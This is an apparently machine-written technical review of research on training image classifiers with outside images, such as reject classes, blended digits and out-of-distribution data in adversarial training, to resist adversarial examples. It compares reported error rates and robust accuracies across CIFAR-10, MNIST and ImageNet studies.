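Two comparisons can't establish that an even histogram makes an outside set useful. House-number images all show much the same thing, while CIFAR-100 has many kinds of object, photographed much like those in CIFAR-10. The variety of the images or their similarity to CIFAR-10 could explain the result equally well.

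### Can a metric identify a good outside set?

Abbasi, Shui and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Metrics for Differentiating Out-of-Distribution Sets*, replaced the histogram with three numerical metrics calculated from a single naive network. Ideally, they would train one augmented classifier on each candidate set and keep the set that gave the fewest errors on new task images and on all the outside sets, but that takes too much computation.

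The first is the entropy of the histogram. If p_k is the share of outside images that the naive network puts in class k, then

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

For ten classes, H reaches its maximum of log 10 ≈ 2.30 when every class receives the same number of images. If the images were split evenly between only five classes, H would be log 5 ≈ 1.61.

A set can have high entropy and still leave gaps, for example if its images form ten tight clusters, each near one corner of a class. The second metric, the coverage ratio, is meant to detect such gaps. For each outside image, Abbasi and colleagues find the k most similar task images, its neighbours, using the features the network computes just before its output. The coverage ratio is the share of task images that are neighbours of at least one outside image. The third metric, the coverage distance, is the average distance between the outside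 images and their neighbours. A good set should have high entropy and a high coverage ratio. If two sets are similar on both, the one with the shorter coverage distance should be preferred.

In the 2020 thesis, Abbasi tested the metrics with k = 4 and up to 10,000 images from each set. They again ranked CIFAR-100 above house numbers as the outside set for CIFAR-10. Classifiers trained with CIFAR-100 rejected an average of 85.10% of outside images, compared with 21.41% for those trained with house numbers. When house numbers were the task, the average was 99.88% with the set the metrics ranked best and 47.23% with the one they ranked worst. For a task with city sounds, the averages were 55.40% and 26.07%, but the classifier with the higher average also rejected 12.02% of ordinary task sounds, six times as many as the other.

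How close the outside images were to the task images mattered less than how well they were spread among them. The average coverage distance from CIFAR-10 images was 2.23 for random noise, 2.39 for house numbers and 2.49 for CIFAR-100. Although noise was the closest of the three, it was among the worst training sets because the naive network put most of it in a few classes.

The metrics don't rank every set correctly. Abbasi also trained networks to give every class equal probability on outside images, then set a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images. A network trained with house numbers, the worst natural set according to the metrics, accepted 75.04% of images from outside sets it had not seen. One trained with ISUN, another set of scene photographs, did slightly worse, accepting 77.03%. One trained with CIFAR-100 accepted 26.13%.

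These tests measure how well a classifier rejects other outside images, not how well it stops attacks. But the thesis includes one transfer test with fast gradient sign images at several perturbation sizes. As the perturbation grew, the naive network made more errors, while the error rate of the network trained with CIFAR-100 fell towards zero. According to Abbasi, larger perturbations move an image further from the task data in feature space, until it reaches the region where the outside images lie and the network rejects it.

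### What do blends of two images add?

Abbasi and colleagues blended the task's own training images to cover the space between classes. They matched an image with the most similar image from another class, as measured in the naive network's feature space, and averaged the two pixel by pixel. For example, a 3 and an 8 would become a faint overlay of both. They weighted the images equally because a blend that was mostly one digit would look too much like a real digit, and training the network to reject it could make the network reject ordinary digits.

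The next table compares four kinds of training data for the reject class. The natural images are printed letters for MNIST and filtered CIFAR-100 photographs for CIFAR-10. The attacked images come from the iterative attack. The figures are again error rates under transferred attacks.

| Task and attack | Naive | Natural images | Blends | Natural images and blends | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
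| MNIST, fast gradient sign | 64.86% | 15.66% | 6.22% | 0.07% | 0% |
| MNIST, targeted | 80.01% | 2.91% | 0.37% | 0% | 0% |
| MNIST, iterative | 74.10% | 37.60% | 1.21% | 0.09% | 0% |
| MNIST, DeepFool | 98.11% | 83.83% | 12.07% | 4.80% | 58.13% |
| MNIST, Carlini-Wagner | 77.51% | 66.51% | 29.50% | 15.01% | 54.00% |
| CIFAR-10, fast gradient sign | 63.84% | 31.29% | 54.09% | 25.39% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 63.76% | 31.75% | 59.17% | 24.32% | 0% |
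| CIFAR-10, iterative | 48.81% | 32.79% | 35.72% | 24.96% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, DeepFool | 43.18% | 22.58% | 40.36% | 16.93% | 39.36% |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner | 57.50% | 35.00% | 43.50% | 21.50% | 54.00% |

(For the targeted attack on digits, the August paper prints error rates of 0.37% for letters and 0.00% for blends. Its own counts of correct and rejected images give 2.91% and 0.37%.)

Abbasi and colleagues had already compared natural images alone with natural images plus blends in April 2018. Some of their figures differ slightly, but the ranking is the same. Averaged over the five attacks, the error rate on digits fell from 80.82% to 42.17% with letters and to 3.97% with letters and blends. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 55.59% to 31.92% with natural images and to 24.88% with natural images and blends.

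For digits, adding blends helped most against the two attacks that letters alone had done least to stop. DeepFool's images end up near the borders between classes. A letter is usually far from these borders, but a blend lies between two digit classes, so learning to reject blends puts the reject class closer to DeepFool's images. Adding blends also gave the reject class more training images, but this can't be the whole explanation, because training with blends and no letters lowered the DeepFool error rate to 12.07%.

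Blends alone helped much less with photographs. The CIFAR-10 network trained only on blends rejected 5.16% of the DeepFool images and 6.93% of the fast gradient sign images. Abbasi points out that a blended digit looks only slightly altered, because the two digits are similar, whereas a blended photograph looks badly distorted. The average of a cat photo and a truck photo may lie between the two classes in pixel space without resembling any image an attack would produce.

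Natural images and blends still worked better together than separately on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, adding blends to TinyImageNet lowered the DeepFool error rate from 22.32% to 18.41%. This fits the recommendation to cover both the empty space around the classes and the borders between them. It's less clear that the combination would make white-box attacks harder, because an attacker could search for a gap between the blends.

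### What does the extra rejection cost?

On ordinary digits, adding blends cost almost nothing. The combined network classified 99.48% of them correctly and rejected 0.08%.

The drawback was greater on CIFAR-10, where the combined network rejected 8.74% of ordinary photographs, up from 5.69% with natural images alone. It classified 86.65% correctly and 4.61% incorrectly, compared with 90.53% and 9.47% for the naive network. On balance, its rejections replaced about 4.9 wrong answers and 3.9 right ones for every 100 photographs.

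That could be a good trade where mistakes do serious harm, but a naive network can make a similar trade by declining to answer when its confidence is low. Abbasi and colleagues don't compare the two methods on attacked images at the same rejection rate, which would show how much of the improvement depends on the reject class.

The combined networks also rejected many attacked images that people could still read. Under the fast gradient sign attack, the combined network classified 0.34% of digits correctly, compared with 35.14% for the naive network, and rejected nearly all the rest.

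### Why not train the reject class on attacked images?

The classifiers trained to reject images from the iterative attack made no errors under any of the three gradient-sign attacks in the table, on either task. On CIFAR-10, the extra training didn't reduce accuracy on ordinary photographs. The classifier labeled 91.66% of them correctly and rejected 0.10%.

The protection did not carry over well to other attacks. The same network rejected 14.12% of DeepFool images and 1.50% of Carlini-Wagner images, so its error rates were close to the naive network's. It also rejected only 0.04% of house numbers, 12.08% of TinyImageNet photographs and 15.90% of LSUN scenes. On CIFAR-100, the network trained on attacked images did slightly worse than the naive one against DeepFool, with an error rate of 25.28% compared with 22.80%.

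Digits were easier, and the digit network trained on attacked images rejected all the characters in Omniglot, a collection of handwriting from many alphabets, and 99.89% of CIFAR-10 photographs converted to grey. But it misclassified more than half of the DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner images. Grosse and colleagues had seen the same weakness in their extra class, which often failed on attacks missing from its training data.

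Average error rates can hide this problem. Over all five attacks on CIFAR-10, Abbasi reports an average error rate of 18.67% for the network trained on attacked images and 22.62% for the one trained on natural images and blends. The first network looks better only because three of the five attacks are variants of the same method. On the other two, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, it averages 46.7%, compared with 19.2% for the second network.

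Hosseini, Chen and colleagues (2017) use a softer version of this design in *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems*. They add a NULL class and train it on attacked images, but give slightly altered images only a small NULL probability. They argue that a classifier required to reject every altered image outright would also reject ordinary images that differ a little from its training data.

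To set the probabilities, they attack the partly trained classifier and record how many pixels the attack must change in each image. If changing a certain number of pixels fools the classifier on 30% of the images, a training image with that many altered pixels gets a NULL probability of 30%. For a digit, the true class gets 63%, and the other nine classes share the remaining 7%.

None of the transferred digits fooled the resulting classifier in the tests. On German traffic signs, almost none of the attacks that changed a few pixels succeeded, and fewer than 10% of fast gradient sign attacks did. Accuracy on unaltered digits was 99.46% with the NULL class and 99.35% without it. On unaltered signs, it was 97.37% with the class and 97.77% without it.

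Hosseini and colleagues blocked most transferred attacks without using any natural outside images. But they tested the defence against weak attackers, who had only 100 labelled digits or 150 labelled signs to train their own network. Some attackers could also query the defended classifier, but this helped little because the classifier usually output NULL. None had access to its gradients, and the researchers did not test DeepFool or the Carlini-Wagner attack.

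### Can synthetic images do the whole job?

Roos trained digit networks with uniform noise, mixed digits (averages of two different digits) and shuffled digits, but no natural outside images or adversarial images. He made each shuffled digit by cutting a digit into square tiles between 1 and 14 pixels wide and rearranging them. With large tiles, the result still has digit-like strokes but no longer forms a digit.

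He trained a baseline network and seven others, one for each combination of the three kinds of image, and repeated this 30 times from different random starting points. The repetition guards against lucky training runs better than the 2018 experiments did. Average accuracy on ordinary digits stayed at about 99% for every combination.

For each of 1,000 digits, he found the smallest ε at which a fast gradient sign image fooled the baseline network. The most common values were near 0.2, and more than 80% were below 0.4. He then tested the other networks on these images. The best combinations misclassified almost none of them, mainly because they rejected the images.

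In a second test, he varied ε from 0 to 1:

| Rejected training images | Result under transferred fast gradient sign images |
|---|---|
| Noise | Only slightly better than the baseline |
| Sets that include mixed digits | Few misclassifications up to ε of about 0.6 |
| Sets that include shuffled digits | Few misclassifications from ε of about 0.5 upwards |
| Sets that include mixed and shuffled digits | Few misclassifications over the whole range |

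Roos attributes the pattern to the geometry of MNIST. Almost every pixel in a digit is close to 0 or 1, so a digit lies near a corner of the 784-dimensional cube of possible images. In a mixed digit, the pixels where the two digits disagree are about 0.5, which puts the image between corners. The fast gradient sign attack also moves digits away from their corners, and at moderate ε the resulting images lie between corners too.

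At ε = 1, the attack pushes nearly every pixel to 0 or 1, and the image ends near a different corner of the pixel space. Shuffled digits also lie near corners, because rearranging the tiles doesn't change the pixel values. Training on them therefore helps most against large perturbations, although many of the attacked images no longer look like digits, so mistakes on them matter less.

On digits, outside images don't have to be natural to stop transferred attacks. Mixed and shuffled digits nearly eliminated errors in these tests, and blends alone did better than printed letters in all five of the 2018 attacks. On CIFAR-10, however, natural photographs did better than blends in all five 2018 attacks. Roos did not test photographs and says it remains to be seen whether his method works on them.

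His best networks also rejected nearly every digit altered with ε above 0.1, including many that a person could identify easily.

Every attacked image in his study was made with the baseline network's gradients, not those of a network trained to reject. He leaves stronger attacks such as PGD to later work. A white-box attacker could search for misclassified images much closer to the original digit than most mixed digits are. Even the midpoint between a digit and the most similar digit of another class can be as far as 4.5 from the original in L2 norm, more than twice the average distance that Carlini and Wagner's direct attacks needed. A network could learn to reject the midpoint and still misclassify an image closer to the original.

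## Do outside images help a classifier that is trained adversarially?

Adversarial training directly targets the space close to each task image, which letters and blends can miss. At every training step, an attack alters the images within a perturbation budget ε, and the classifier learns to give the altered images their correct labels. For example, if the attack makes the classifier label a 3 as an 8, the classifier is still trained to label that image 3.

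Lee, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Removing Undesirable Feature Contributions Using Out-of-Distribution Data*, tested whether adding outside images improves on adversarial training alone. Their classifiers have no reject class, so rejections can't affect the measured robust accuracy.

### How does the training use outside images?

Lee and colleagues fill half of each training batch with task images and half with outside images. Every outside image gets a label that gives all the task classes equal probability. They call the method out-of-distribution data augmented training. Its adversarial version minimises

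$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\, y)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outside}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x_o+\delta,\, u)\Big]$$

where L is the cross-entropy loss, u is the label with equal probabilities, and λ is the weight given to the outside images. (The paper writes α for this weight.) In the first term, the attack looks for a change that makes the classifier mislabel a task image. In the second, it looks for a change that makes the classifier favour one class for an outside image, and training then reduces that preference.

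The standard version has no attack in either term of the loss. This is the same loss that Hendrycks and colleagues used to detect unfamiliar images, but Lee and colleagues use it to improve accuracy on the task itself. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their adversarial version is practically identical to a 2020 method for reducing overconfidence.

### Why might pictures of something else improve robustness?

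Their theory divides the features a network detects into robust and non-robust ones. A robust feature, perhaps an animal's overall shape, is strongly related to the class and hard to change with a small perturbation. A non-robust feature, perhaps a faint texture pattern, also helps predict the class, but a small perturbation can reverse it.

The model has two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, with one robust feature z₁ and d non-robust features z₂ to z_{d+1}. Writing N(m, v) for a normal distribution with mean m and variance v, the features are

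$$\text{task images:}\quad z_1 \sim N(y, a^2), \qquad z_k \sim N(\eta y, 1)$$

$$\text{outside images:}\quad z_1 \sim N(0, b^2), \qquad z_k \sim N(\eta q, 1)$$

All the features of a task image tend to point towards its class. An outside image belongs to neither class, so its robust feature averages zero. Its non-robust features still point towards a hidden label q, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. For example, a photograph of a brick wall might contain patterns that the network associates with cats. The constant η measures how strongly the non-robust features point towards a label.

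The model therefore assumes that task images and outside images have the same kind of non-robust features. Lee and colleagues base this assumption on earlier research in which perturbations learned from paintings, cartoons or medical images fooled classifiers of ordinary photographs. The theorems start from this assumption, so they can't show whether it holds for a particular pair of datasets.

The classifier gives class +1 the probability σ(w·z), where w holds one weight per feature and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). The robust feature starts with a weight of 0, and each non-robust feature starts with a weight of 1/d. Such a classifier can be accurate but is easy to attack. Lee and colleagues keep the features fixed and work out how adversarial training on outside images, with a target probability of 0.5, would change the weights.

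Theorem 1 describes the attacked images. The attack raises the loss by moving the probability further from 0.5, in the direction it already leans. On average, this moves each non-robust feature by some amount s towards the hidden label. (The paper calls this amount λ.) The robust feature stays where it was, because it has no weight:

$$\mathbb{E}[\bar z_1] = \mathbb{E}[z_1], \qquad \mathbb{E}[\bar z_k] \approx \mathbb{E}[z_k] + s\,q$$

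Suppose η = 3, s = 1 and the hidden label is +1. The non-robust features average 3 before the attack and 4 after it, so the classifier gives class +1 a probability of about 98% when it should give 50%.

Theorem 2 gives the expected gradient of the loss for each weight:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1}\right] \approx 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k}\right] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}(\eta + s)$$

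The gradient for a weight is its feature's value times the error in the probability. In the example, that is about 4 × 0.48 = 1.9. The theorem gives 2 because it assumes the classifier is completely certain. If the hidden label is −1, the feature and the error both change sign, so their product is still positive. Training therefore shrinks the weights on the non-robust features. The robust feature averages zero, so its weight hardly changes.

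Theorem 3 covers a classifier that has already put some positive weight on the robust feature, as it should after training on task images. The attack then moves the robust feature towards the hidden label too, and the gradients become

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_1}\right] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}s, \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k}\right] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}(\eta + s)$$

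In the example, these are 0.5 and 2. Outside images now weaken the classifier's use of the robust feature as well, though more slowly than its use of the other features. Training on task images has to offset this, so the weight λ must not be too large.

These gradients apply to particular starting weights rather than to the end of training, and a real network's features change as it learns. Experiments are needed to measure how much outside images help in practice.

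### How much did robust accuracy rise?

For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Lee and colleagues took a million outside images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of small photographs. They chose the images for CIFAR-10 by training a classifier with an eleventh class for outside images and keeping those it assigned to that class most confidently. The extra class works like a reject class, but they used it only to select images. Their third task used ten ImageNet classes, shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, with outside images from the other 990 classes.

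They added outside images to two kinds of adversarial training, ordinary training on PGD images and TRADES, which balances accuracy on unaltered images against stability under attack. Total batch size and training length were the same with and without outside images, so the classifiers trained with outside images saw half as many task images.

The next table gives accuracy before and after adding outside images. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most about 8/255, and the third column of figures comes from an attack that uses the Carlini-Wagner loss instead of cross-entropy.

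| Task and training | Unaltered images | PGD, 100 steps | Carlini-Wagner loss, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 87.48% → 86.63% | 49.92% → 56.77% | 50.80% → 52.38% | 48.29% → 49.98% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 85.24% → 86.76% | 55.69% → 59.66% | 54.04% → 55.71% | 52.83% → 54.63% |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 61.37% → 61.54% | 24.66% → 30.02% | 24.68% → 27.85% | 22.76% → 25.36% |
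| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 58.84% → 63.07% | 30.24% → 34.23% | 27.97% → 29.02% | 26.91% → 27.83% |
| Ten ImageNet classes, ordinary | 82.80% → 81.91% | 48.77% → 59.03% | 48.86% → 54.69% | 48.34% → 53.83% |

Robust accuracy rose in every comparison, and accuracy on unaltered images never fell by more than a point. But under AutoAttack, which combines several strong attacks, the gains were about a quarter to a half as large as under PGD.

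The gains on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, between 0.9 and 2.6 points, are small enough that differences between training runs could matter. Lee and colleagues report only one figure per classifier here, with no measure of spread, and that figure is the network's best robustness on the test set during the later part of training. But all five comparisons show a gain, and the 5.5-point gain on the ImageNet classes would be hard to attribute to chance.

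They also tried CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another and needs no outside images. Adding it to ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10 raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack to 49.05%, less than a point below the result with outside images. Accuracy on unaltered images was 89.35%, almost three points higher.

### Why did PGD show a larger gain than AutoAttack?

On CIFAR-10 with ordinary adversarial training, robust accuracy was 1.63 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. With outside images, the difference grew to 6.79 points. So for at least 6.79% of the test images, AutoAttack found an adversarial version within the budget that PGD had missed. The outside images made PGD less reliable at finding adversarial examples, which accounts for most of the 6.85-point gain in robust accuracy measured under PGD.

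Running PGD for longer barely lowered robust accuracy. With the same outside images and λ = 1, it was 57.45% after 20 steps and 56.77% after 100. Switching to the Carlini-Wagner loss lowered it much more, to 52.38% after 100 steps.

Lee and colleagues suggest that outside images contain many of the features PGD exploits but fewer of those that a more selective attack uses. They also varied λ on CIFAR-10, and the results under the two attacks moved in opposite directions:

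| λ | PGD, 20 steps | Carlini-Wagner loss, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.45% | 52.65% |
| 2 | 58.25% | 52.16% |
| 3 | 58.31% | 52.02% |
| 4 | 59.04% | 51.71% |
| 5 | 59.48% | 51.24% |

A developer who tested only with PGD would choose λ = 5. But under the Carlini-Wagner loss, that setting is hardly better than ordinary adversarial training without outside images, which scored 51.11%.

Lee and colleagues argue that the AutoAttack results rule out obfuscated gradients as the source of the improvement. That is reasonable for the 1.69 points that remained under AutoAttack, but not for the other five points. The 1.69-point gain suggests that slightly more images have no adversarial version within the budget. Lee and colleagues did not measure minimum distortion, so it's unknown how much further away the nearest adversarial images were.

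### Does the choice of outside images still matter?

Lee and colleagues compared several sources of outside images, using 20-step attacks on classifiers with ordinary adversarial training. Images of house numbers helped a little, although they had done almost nothing for the CIFAR-10 reject class in the 2018 transfer tests.

| Task | Outside images | Unaltered images | PGD | Carlini-Wagner loss |
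|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 87.48% | 50.41% | 51.11% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 86.16% | 53.70% | 52.21% |
| CIFAR-10 | Characters from The Simpsons | 86.79% | 53.88% | 52.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Fashion products | 85.84% | 53.27% | 51.70% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | None | 82.80% | 49.00% | 48.91% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | Photographs of places | 82.37% | 59.86% | 56.23% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | VisDA-17 images, without backgrounds | 82.46% | 55.34% | 53.80% |

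Cartoon characters look nothing like cats or trucks, so even a small gain from them supports the idea that very different images share some non-robust features. The fashion and VisDA-17 images, which have no background, helped least. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that non-robust features come from the visual complexity of natural images. The tests didn't include AutoAttack, however, and on CIFAR-10 the gains under the Carlini-Wagner loss were only 0.6 to 1.1 points.

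The method can also reduce accuracy on unaltered images more when the task is harder. When the ten ImageNet classes were all breeds of dog, outside images from other ImageNet classes raised robust accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner loss from 14.81% to 17.1%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 53.64% to 48.24%.

### What happens without any attacks in training?

The standard version would directly test whether natural outside images alone make a classifier harder to attack, because it uses no adversarial images and has no reject class where an attack could get stuck.

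Lee and colleagues' feature model gives some reason to expect a benefit. Without an attack on the outside images, s is 0, and the approximation in Theorem 2 still gives a gradient of η/2 on each non-robust weight. With η = 3, that is 1.5, compared with 2 when the attack is included. Unaltered outside images should therefore also make the classifier depend less on features that are easy to perturb. Training on unaltered task images has the opposite effect, because those features help predict the class.

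But Lee and colleagues tested classifiers trained this way only on unaltered images, so their results don't show how such a classifier would respond to an attack. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy over five runs rose from 94.46% to 95.20% with the full training set, and from 65.44% to 72.49% with only 2,500 task images.

The missing test would be more likely to reveal a difference if it used smaller budgets, or an attack that searches for the smallest successful change. Their ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier had a robust accuracy of 0% at the usual budget, so another classifier could take noticeably larger changes to fool and still score 0%.

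### What if an attack starts from an outside image?

An attacker can start with an image from outside the classifier's task. In *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) altered such images until a classifier assigned them to a chosen task class. In one of their physical tests, a traffic-sign classifier labeled their printed custom signs as the chosen road sign in 95.2% of cases.

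Ordinary adversarial training protects less against attacks that start from outside images, because it trains the network only on perturbed task images. Sehwag and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network using targeted PGD with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The attack reached a randomly chosen target class for 22.9% of CIFAR-10 images, 44.9% of ImageNet images and 87.9% of random noise images. Handwritten digits were an exception, at 5.1%.

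They then added a background class, or reject class, and included 5,000 ImageNet images in the adversarial training. The network learned to put these images in the background class whether or not an attack had altered them. The attack success rate for new ImageNet images fell from 44.9% to 7.4%. Training with 5,000 images from VOC12, another photograph collection, lowered it to 15.8%, so some of the protection carried over between sources. With a single outside source, accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images fell by at most one percentage point.

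This is a large improvement, but against a different threat from the one Abbasi and Gagné studied. The attack here succeeds if the classifier accepts an image of a building as, for example, a truck, while theirs has to make the classifier label a cat as a truck. The classifier's boundary between buildings and trucks can become harder to cross without any change to its boundary between cats and trucks.

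Sehwag and colleagues also tested attacks on the task images and found that robust accuracy remained largely unchanged, so the outside images did not noticeably help the network keep its correct answers. Robust accuracy doesn't distinguish wrong answers from rejections, so some successful attacks might have become rejections without affecting it.

The result doesn't necessarily conflict with Lee and colleagues' gains, because they used a million outside images instead of 5,000 and labeled them with equal probabilities for every class instead of putting them in a class of their own.

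### Do extra images of the task's own classes help more?

A classifier can learn more from a new photograph of a cat than from one of a building. In the feature model, both photographs help it learn which features to ignore, but only the cat helps it learn which robust features to use. Extra task images with reliable labels are hard to find, which is partly why Lee and colleagues used outside images.

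One solution is pseudo-labelling, in which a classifier trained on the original data labels a large collection of new images. In 2019, Carmon and colleagues did this with images from 80 Million Tiny Images, which was also the source of Lee and colleagues' outside images. RobustBench lists Carmon and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier at 59.53% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, about five points above Lee and colleagues' best result with outside images in the table. The classifiers' training set-ups differed, so the extra data may not explain the whole gap.

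Outside images can also help when combined with pseudo-labelled task images. Lee and colleagues expected outside images to matter less as they added more pseudo-labelled images, but they still improved robust accuracy when there were many pseudo-labelled images. Adding outside images also improved Carmon and colleagues' method under AutoAttack. This may be because outside images keep the classifier from memorising the pseudo-labels that are wrong.

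More recent methods generate the extra images with a diffusion model, which learns to turn noise into images. The widely used version needs no extra real photographs because the diffusion model is trained on the task's training set. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) compares CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with different numbers of generated images.

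| Generated images | Network | Training epochs | Unaltered images | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | WideResNet-34-10 | 200 | 84.62% | 55.27% |
| 1 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 400 | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| 20 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 2,400 | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| 50 million | WideResNet-70-16 | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 50 million | Vision transformer | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |

A million generated task images came with a gain of about eight points, compared with less than two for Lee and colleagues' million outside images. But the networks and the length of training also changed between rows, so the number of images can't explain the whole gain. On ImageNet, Huang and colleagues trained the same two networks with and without four million generated images. With the added images, robust accuracy at a budget of 4/255 rose from 49.40% to 54.34% for one network and from 51.62% to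 54.88% for the other.

The paper's own addition is to train the classifier's internal features to match those of the diffusion model. This raised the vision transformer's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 72.03% and its accuracy on unaltered images to 95.13%. These comparisons don't include outside images, so they can't show whether such images would still help a classifier already trained on 50 million generated ones.

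### How robust are the leading classifiers?

In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 classifier on RobustBench had a robust accuracy of 73.71% at a budget of 8/255, and 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images. It dates from 2024 and was trained with 300 million generated images. The CIFAR-100 leader was trained with 50 million and, according to RobustBench, had a robust accuracy of 42.66%. Both classifiers depend on images generated to resemble the task's own data, rather than on natural images from outside it.

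The second-placed CIFAR-10 entry, MeanSparse, shows that even AutoAttack can overestimate robustness. It applies an extra operation to the features of an adversarially trained network. Under the standard AutoAttack, its robust accuracy was 75.28%, which would have put it first. An attack that replaced the gradient of that operation with an approximation lowered its robust accuracy to 73.10%.

Most published defences are well below this level. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 98 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on RobustBench from 2018 to 2024. Their robust accuracy averaged 53.44%. Their accuracy on unaltered images averaged 87.49%, about 7.6 points below that of ordinary classifiers with the same or a similar architecture. The ten most robust averaged 93.65% on unaltered images, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier of any design.
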